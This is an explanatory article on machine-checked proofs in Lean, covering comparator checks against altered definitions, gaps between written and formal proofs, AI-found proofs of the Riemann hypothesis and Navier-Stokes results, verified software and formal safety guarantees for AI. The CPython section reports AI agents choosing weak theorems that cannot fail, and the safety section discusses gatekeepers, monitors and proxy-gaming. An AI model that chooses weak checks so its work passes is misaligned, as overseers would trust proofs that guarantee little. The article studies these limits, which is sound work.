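def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop := True
theorem flt : FermatsLastTheorem := trivial
```

The first line defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as a proposition that is true by definition, and the second proves it. Anyone would notice the trick in a two-line file, but in a library with thousands of files, the altered definition could be much subtler and appear far from the theorem.

A tool called comparator deals with this problem. The user needs a separate "challenge" file that states the theorem, imports only trusted material such as mathlib, and has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of the proof. Comparator finds the same theorem in the submitted code and checks that the statement is identical, including the definitions it depends on. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, because an author can declare a theorem as a new axiom instead of proving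 it. Finally, comparator runs the proof through one or more kernels. The two-line proof above would fail at the comparison because a proper challenge file would define Fermat's Last Theorem as a statement about powers of whole numbers.

With the challenge file, a person needs to read only that file and whatever it imports beyond trusted libraries, instead of searching the whole submission for altered definitions. Comparator can't check whether the challenge states the theorem correctly. If somebody had used Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat as the challenge, comparator would have checked the submission for a proof of the faulty version.

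Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends comparator for the kernel question too, in a "paranoid" mode.

### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

A proof can pass all four tests while the accompanying paper remains unchecked. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the word "autoformalisation" for two different jobs. In the first, the formal statement is already in place, and an AI uses a written proof as a guide to finding a formal proof. This job is done when Lean accepts the result. In the second, the AI must translate the whole text, so that each definition, lemma and step of reasoning in Lean corresponds to one in the original. Lean cannot confirm that they correspond.

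The simplest example is the true theorem that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Researchers gave a chatbot, GPT-6 Astra Ultra, this false proof of it: the polynomial factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative for those values of x.

Both halves of the argument are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the proposed factorisation gives (−1)(1)² = −1. The argument also takes x − 1 to be nonnegative throughout the range, but it is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative when x is at least −1, so the product is nonnegative.

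Bastounis and colleagues asked the chatbot to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation and returned a correct proof, which Lean rightly accepted. But a student who took this as confirmation that the original homework was correct would have been misled.

The chatbot also replaced a correct argument with a different correct one. The theorem was about a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. If one multiplies A by itself and adds up the diagonal entries, the total is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal become zero. The Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that the total is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. The Lean proof is shorter and arguably nicer, but the user had asked the chatbot to translate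 the written one.

These substitutions follow from how people usually set up the task. The AI writes a formal proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the proof's reasoning with the original. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding another argument.

The same thing happened with a much larger proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a smooth flow under an external force can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a long paper and an autoformalised Lean proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers working on Navier-Stokes that month were using Lean in a new way, as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could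 follow. The blog also reports that one mathematician, Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. One of the paper's lemmas concerns an operation N⁻¹, which undoes a derivative: given a function F, it finds the function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives. With ‖·‖ₘ for the largest value that a function or any of its first m derivatives reaches, the two versions are:

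- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄;
- in the Lean code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's because it requires control of five derivatives of F beyond the m on the left, rather than four, to reach the same kind of conclusion.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|, and a bound on each extra derivative of F shrinks the estimate by about the same factor. In the paper's proof, four extra derivatives leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. Their sum over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions because the power is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that leaves a fourth power instead of a third, which requires one more derivative. Since the Lean theorem assumes that F has derivatives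 of every order, a fifth is always available, which is presumably why the weaker bound was enough for the final result.

They found a bigger gap in their other detailed comparison. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code has a different bound from the paper and derives it differently, so neither bound can easily replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. They object that the kernel's acceptance of the code doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The lemma with four derivatives may well be true, but Lean has not checked it, so a mathematician who wants to cite it needs a referee to read it first.

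The researchers used GPT-6 Astra Ultra to help with the comparison, and in about three minutes it found the line where four derivatives had become five. They then confirmed the mismatch by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. This suggests that models can speed up the checking of translations. However, the researchers had named the lemma in the prompt and mentioned that they suspected a mistranslation, so the example doesn't show how often a model would notice one unprompted.

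### Why no translator can be right about every text

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook whose author lists infinitely many polynomial equations, each with an unknown n and some other unknowns, and picks one. She defines N as the smallest natural number n for which that equation has no solution in the other unknowns. She sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

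The algebra is trivial, but it assumes that N exists. The equation may have a solution for every n, and then N and r are undefined and the remark refers to nothing. A faithful translator would have to translate the passage if N exists and refuse if it doesn't.

Deciding which is harder than it looks. Even for a single value of n, no algorithm can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution. This negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem has been known since 1970. Suppose someone had a device that could solve the halting problem, the undecidable problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. The device could settle the question for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on. This search would eventually find N if it exists, but would otherwise go on for ever without revealing that N doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that when the equations have at least nine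 further unknowns, no program could decide every case, even with the device. They extend the argument to ambiguities at every level of the standard ranking of undecidable problems, and say informally that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

Lean doesn't correct a translator's wrong guess. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function will set N to 0 and r to 1. Lean will then accept the identity, because (1 + 1)² equals 1 + 2 + 1. The formal theorem is true, but it uses a value of r that the textbook never defined.

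The result is narrower than its summary suggests. It rules out a translator that handles every text in an infinite family correctly, but it doesn't limit how well a translator can do on the papers mathematicians actually write. It also applies to human translators who follow a fixed procedure. In practice, a sensible translator of the textbook would state the existence of N as an explicit assumption and leave the author to prove it. The theorem also doesn't prevent a person from reading a short formal statement and seeing that it is right.

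Meta's ATLAS project is better evidence of how hard translation is at present. In May 2026 Meta's researchers announced that they had autoformalised large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks, producing some 45,000 formal declarations, and had used AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who opened the files and were less impressed. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which the researchers claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that, in algebraic geometry, the project had proved only what was already in mathlib and failed on everything else. These comments cover only two of the 26 books, but a few experienced readers were enough to find errors that the AI checks had missed.

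### The Riemann hypothesis

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided the problem of translation because there was no written proof to translate. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be.

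On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Alpöge wrote that he was not posting a paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later said this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still too long for a referee to read.

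Mathematicians started checking the code the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of the checks he ran at MIT with the help of Claude Code. All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and Lean's kernel finished rechecking them one by one about an hour and a half later. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole exported proof shortly after 19:00, after running for 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, accepted it at 21:19 in just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche had declined the proof because it didn't support one of the data types involved, a failure of completeness that a newer version fixed.

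The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The joint statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through the questions Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement.

| Question | How people settled it for the Riemann hypothesis | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in mathlib | People |
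| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof | A computer |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche matched the theorem against a separate file that imports only mathlib | A computer, once people have supplied the separate file |
| Does it rely on a kernel bug? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the proof | Computers running different programs |

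The checkers worked on an exported file that contains the proof but no runnable code, so malicious instructions in Alpöge's library could not have interfered with them. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled mathlib files in his copy were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. A modified mathlib could have changed the meaning of the theorem. In his audit, he found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

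Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on mathlib. If the statement had been new, all this machinery would still have left a large job for people.

In words, the formal statement is that for every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, if s is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis leaves out. In the Lean code they are written as −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. As in Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat, n can be 0, but adding 1 makes the list start correctly at −2. The zeta function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes s = 1 to make that value irrelevant.

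A reader also has to trust mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is more than one line long. Loeffler and Stoll built it for general use and, in the same project, proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof. The people who wrote and vetted the statement were also not trying to get this particular proof accepted. Axiom's classification had neither advantage, because its crucial definitions came from an AI-generated library and few people, if any, had read them closely.

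The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis, one of five main theorems in the library. Con-leche matched all five to the challenge file, but people still have to read the other four to check that they mean what Alpöge says. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains all five and reports a separate check of the code at the University of Waterloo, which also finished without errors on 21 November.

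Torres reports that on 20 November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a written proof of the same generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a second mathematician had already spent months reading it. Some eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil reported that AI models had helped several people find problems in it. Someone now has to work out how serious those problems are, whereas the much longer Lean proof had a definite verdict within a day.

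Written accounts of Alpöge's proof will also need refereeing. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page working draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, that explains the argument for the zeta function. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean proof establishes the hypothesis without the draft, but it doesn't show that the thirteen assumptions are true or that the draft describes the formal argument correctly.

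## Writing specifications for software and AI behaviour

Number theorists had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and mathlib already had a formal statement of it. Most people who want something checked have no such statement. A company that orders payroll software, or a government that wants chatbots to be safe, has to write down exactly what it wants before a kernel can check anything.

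Outside mathematics, proof checking is easiest to try on software. A program is as precisely defined as a polynomial, so a proof assistant can check claims about it. To verify a program, one states as a theorem that it meets its specification on every possible input, then proves the theorem.

### Proving that a sorting function sorts

Consider a function that puts a list of numbers in order by insertion. It leaves an empty list alone. With any other list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts that number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. A programmer could test the function on thousands of lists. A proof covers lists of every length:

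1. The empty list is in order.
2. Inserting a number into an ordered list in this way gives another ordered list.
3. So if the function puts every list of length n in order, it also does so for every list of length n + 1.

The output is therefore always in order, but that isn't enough to make the function correct. A function that throws away its input and returns the empty list also passes, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. In Lean, the two requirements fit on one line:

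```lean
(sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half means that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The second half means that the output contains the same numbers as the input `xs`, each the same number of times. Without the requirement that the counts match, a function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and still meet the specification.

For a list of numbers, exactly one output meets both requirements. But the specification doesn't cover speed. A function that tries every ordering until it finds the right one would pass, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. If the list contains customer records sorted by surname, the specification also leaves open which of two Smiths comes first, and only the user knows whether these gaps matter.

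*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a real case of the empty-list mistake. GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although a function that always returns the empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by altering examples of correct output and testing whether the altered versions still satisfied the specification.

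That check needs someone to supply examples of correct output. If a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the right answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and Lahiri points out that only the user can say which. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user about those. In a study of 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the result is plausible because judging one example is easier than judging a formula or a whole program.

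Another way to get a specification that people can judge is to write a slow program that is obviously correct, as de Moura (2026) suggests in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* A sorting function that tries every ordering is too slow for 20 numbers, but anyone can see that its answer would be right. An AI can then write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same result.

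### A verified compression library

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The proofs are about the Lean version, so they don't cover the C code already in use.

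The first version of the theorem applied only to data smaller than a gigabyte, a limit Claude chose in order to complete the proof. In the June version on Lean's website (2026), the caller sets the limit.

This theorem is short and easy to understand, but it has gaps. It would hold even if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, though zlib's tests would catch that. Less obviously, it covers only the decompression of data that the library itself has compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor produced.

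In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes describes trying to break the library with files like that. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to try to make it fail. After about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two faults outside that code.

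One fault was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the library tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could crash the program by listing a size of several exabytes. Nobody had written a specification for this part of the library, so it had no theorems.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes of memory. It computed that sum as a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime then set aside about 23 bytes and tried to read a vastly larger amount into them. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this bug, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.

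kirancodes compares the result to a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler that is partly verified. Its testers found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes but did find some in the unverified front end. In both cases the proofs worked where people had applied them. The archive fault would have been easy to prevent with a specification that limits how much memory a file can demand. The runtime fault is harder to guard against in this way, because a proof about a Lean program takes the runtime for granted.

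### Copying CPython into Lean

zlib's format has a clear written standard, but the programming language Python has no precise definition. Its manual covers normal use, and in the odd cases "Python" means whatever CPython does, the program that runs almost all Python code. In November 2026 Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, reported on a project in which AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 are translating CPython into Lean. Each function goes through four steps:

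1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and the way its numbers wrap around when they get too big.
2. It runs the copy and the real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs and treats any disagreement as a mistake in the copy.
3. It states something that should always be true of the function and proves it, or proves that it is false.
4. A second agent, which did not do the work, compares it with the original and tries to break it.

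By then the second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered 16% of CPython, excluding code with nothing to check. The Lean code had 613,318 lines, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The project also produced 418 bug reports. Most describe small bugs, but about 55 describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash Python or corrupt its memory. A crash is clearly a bug, but in some of the other cases somebody may have to decide what Python should do, because no written definition settles it.

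De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", which is true if someone has fixed the statement in advance, but here the agents chose their own statements. At first, Andrews and Zhang asked them to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. The agents did so, and all the proofs were correct, but another review of some of the functions rejected more than half of them. In one file, only 21% passed.

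Many of the theorems were too weak to be useful. For example, one CPython function counts the numbers in a range. An agent could prove that any number the function returns is at least zero, but this would also be true of a function that always crashes or one that is off by one when counting down. A theorem that the function always returns the right count rules out both errors. The reviewing agent now checks for every proof whether a broken version of the function could also pass. Lahiri's automated check uses the same idea when it alters correct outputs.

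Stricter review greatly changed the results. In the file that implements Python's types, the reviewer accepted none of 142 functions in the first round and 135 in the fifth. Progress wasn't steady in another file, where the number of accepted functions fell from 35 of 39 to 29 over several rounds before reaching 37. The number can fall because, when a reviewer finds that an accepted proof is wrong about real Python, the project withdraws that proof and everything that relied on it.

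A valid proof can be wrong about real Python if the copy is inaccurate. For example, the copy of the code that writes data in JSON, a common text format, assumed that the computer would never run out of memory, but real computers can. The project therefore also tests each accepted statement against the real program, though these tests cover only some inputs.

The second agent's verdict is a judgement, so the figure of 4,071 depends on how good that judgement is. The kernels that confirm the proofs can't confirm that the theorems are worth proving.

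*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three existing codebases, wrote the specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems, with almost no human involvement. They also found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Finding a bug is useful wherever the specification came from, because someone can confirm the bug by looking at the code. It is harder to judge the value of the theorems until someone has read what they state.

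### Safety guarantees for AI systems

The most ambitious plan for formal checking is to apply it to what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
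- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank. The world model would describe how the temperature responds to each setting of the burner. The specification might require that the chance of exceeding 80 degrees in a day stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that no sequence of settings the AI might choose breaks this limit.

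Verifying a sorting program requires no world model, because the specification only relates the program's input to its output, but proving a system safe does require one, because safety depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty. They reason that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so even a small error in the model can greatly weaken the guarantee if the system runs for long enough.

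They also rank safety specifications by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. A panel of human judges relying on their intuitions is at level 1, just above having no specification. Level 7, the highest, is a specification that covers everything people might want in every context.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as AI systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to tell what it believes. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. The same problems arise with a rule against lying. Replacing "harm" with something easier to measure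 is risky too, because a system that optimises hard for the substitute may find advice that satisfies it but is still harmful.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of misinformation, which can be a genuine photograph shown out of context. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

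Harm to others is hard to specify even when only software is involved. A commenter on Dickson's post accepts that a developer could prove a program secure against attack, since the specification only has to describe how that program should behave. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the internet could go wrong.

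Dickson's main objection is to the world model. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that no proof can establish that the symbols match the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which guaranteed that the software would run as designed but not that the rover would land safely. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the limit of the field. A proof that a new virus is harmless would require a model of the human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says such a model is far beyond present science.

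Defenders of the proposal reply that a model can be reliable without predicting exact values. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be all that a safety proof needs. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge. Defenders also argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least lets people inspect them.

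This is a good answer for the chemical tank, where engineers know which quantity to limit. It helps less with the virus or the chatbot, because there is no obvious equivalent of a cautious temperature model for how a sentence might affect a reader.

Another reply is to verify narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a proof that would not require simulating a human body. Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers Dickson criticises, commented under the post that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start, and that the priority should be to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. Both suggestions are sensible, but they make the task possible by reducing what has to be proved. For example, a synthesiser that cannot make any pathogen on a list may still make one that isn't on it.

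Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what a system should aim for, and that AI can help write one, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. TiCoder already does something similar for small programs. The person reviewing such a case still needs to know which answer is right, and people often disagree about that when the question is whether something is harmful.

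### Progress since 2024

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple initially directed. Its original purpose was to show that AI could do useful work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

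The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire the needed abilities anyway. The agency later dropped a planned round of funding for systems that control physical processes and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects instead. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

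ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. The programme will now work mostly on software, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already accepted that verification is useful, but this doesn't show that physical world models failed. Earlier work supports the focus on software. In HACMS, a US military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

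The proponents were right that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis went well past that level. Dickson had granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he thought the greatest difficulties lay in the models and the specifications. The evidence of the past two years gives much less reason to think he was wrong about those difficulties.

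### When a specification is worth writing

Formalisation moves human judgement from the output to the specification. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them as AI produces more proofs. Her programme funds research on how people can audit these, and on how to decide which risks a specification should allow when the people affected disagree. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system contains choices about values that a proof can't settle.

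Judging a specification instead of the output is worthwhile when the specification is much easier to judge. Anyone who understands the one-line specification for sorting can accept any program proven to meet it without reading the program, however long it is. This advantage shrinks as the number of specifications grows. Any one of the CPython theorems may be easier to understand than the C code it describes, but few people will read 18,898 of them.

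For advice, though, a single answer is usually easier to judge than a specification. A doctor may need only a minute to see that a chatbot's answer to one patient is dangerous, but would struggle to tell whether a formal definition of "harmful advice" is right for every patient. A mistake in that definition could affect every answer the chatbot gives.

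## What correctness leaves unjudged in mathematics and code

A proof can pass every check described so far and still disappoint the people who read it. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One proof is by induction. The formula holds for n = 1, since 1 × 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If it holds for some n, adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which simplifies to (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so the formula holds for n + 1 too. Another proof is to write the sum forwards, then backwards on the line below. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two lines together make n(n + 1), and one line is half of that.

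Lean accepts both proofs, so anyone who prefers one is judging something other than correctness. Many readers would say that the second shows where the formula comes from, while the first only confirms a formula that somebody else had to think of.

### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

For most of the history of mathematics, whoever found a hard proof usually understood it and could explain it to others. AI has separated finding a proof from understanding it. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration about this. One of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

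The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the proof until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. If a company announces solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, that understanding may not follow. Supervisors also choose problems to develop their students' skills, and a machine's answer doesn't develop them.

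Wei's fourth condition for a verifiable task was that the check should track real quality. A proof checker's kernel tracks truth extremely well, but the medallists complain that mathematicians have always wanted more from a proof than truth.

Not all the signatories were long-standing critics of AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

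Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the declaration will age badly. In his reply, one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested, so building on machine-checked proofs would extend an existing habit. If interpreting an AI's proof takes many people, that may usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", giving the example of finding longitude, once a great scientific challenge that nobody mourns now that GPS does it.

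The comparison with GPS works for someone who only needs the theorem. An engineer can rely on a bound without knowing why it holds, just as a sailor can use GPS without knowing how the satellites keep time. The comparison works less well for someone who hopes to reuse the method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects some of OpenAI's October results to have practical value if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them and use those ideas in new ways. He adds that people could instead leave that work to AI models. Whether Nguyen is right therefore depends partly on how well AI can build on proofs that no person has understood.

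Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want above all to understand and value problems as a means to that. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along the spectrum, and he worries that the declaration could be read as a claim that many of them, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

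Gowers does not dismiss understanding. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the differences after that are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always ends in a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers up to n). This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later met it in class. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him.

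Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, also agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he objects that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. This is a fair criticism of the institutions, but it doesn't refute the medallists' point. Counting papers was a poor proxy before AI, and it is a worse one when a company can release hundreds in a day.

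### How digested a proof is

Tao's post of 20 November 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), lists three new results from most to least "digested". The results are by Levent Alpöge, with collaborators on the first two. All three relied heavily on AI, and each came with a Lean proof.

The first result concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. It shows that a smooth flow can blow up in finite time even when no outside force acts on it. The researchers had written a proof that people can read. The second result is the same statement for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao called that paper "technically human-readable". Its strategy is clear and follows a route that experts had expected. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape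 at different scales, and rigorous estimates then turn this into an exact solution. But the paper still needed work to become a properly written proof. The third result was a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which existed only as Lean code. Tao expected people to take some time to digest it, but noted that they could at least ask its human author for help.

A year earlier, in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, Tao had said that a machine-generated proof can be completely correct and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that people produce as they work towards a proof. Mathematicians then have to produce that insight separately, as they are now doing for the Riemann hypothesis.

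A proof in ordinary prose doesn't guarantee understanding either. Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most and perhaps all of the papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read, even for experts. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He told her that the paper "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

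The number theorist Frank Calegari is enthusiastic about what AI can do for mathematics, but in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026) he calls the papers "atrociously written" despite "some tremendous ideas", and says that some are wrong. He compares the release to dumping smudged copies of the classification of finite simple groups all over the floor of a group theorist's office in 1970. Nobody has surveyed readers systematically, so these complaints don't show how many of the papers are this bad. But Calegari probably isn't just hostile to AI, since he admires the ideas.

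Calegari also draws a lesson from what happened after the classification was announced. Many mathematicians lost interest in finite groups, although good questions remained, such as why the largest sporadic group, the Monster, exists at all. He wants universities to hire people who go back and look for ideas that were missed when a famous problem was solved quickly.

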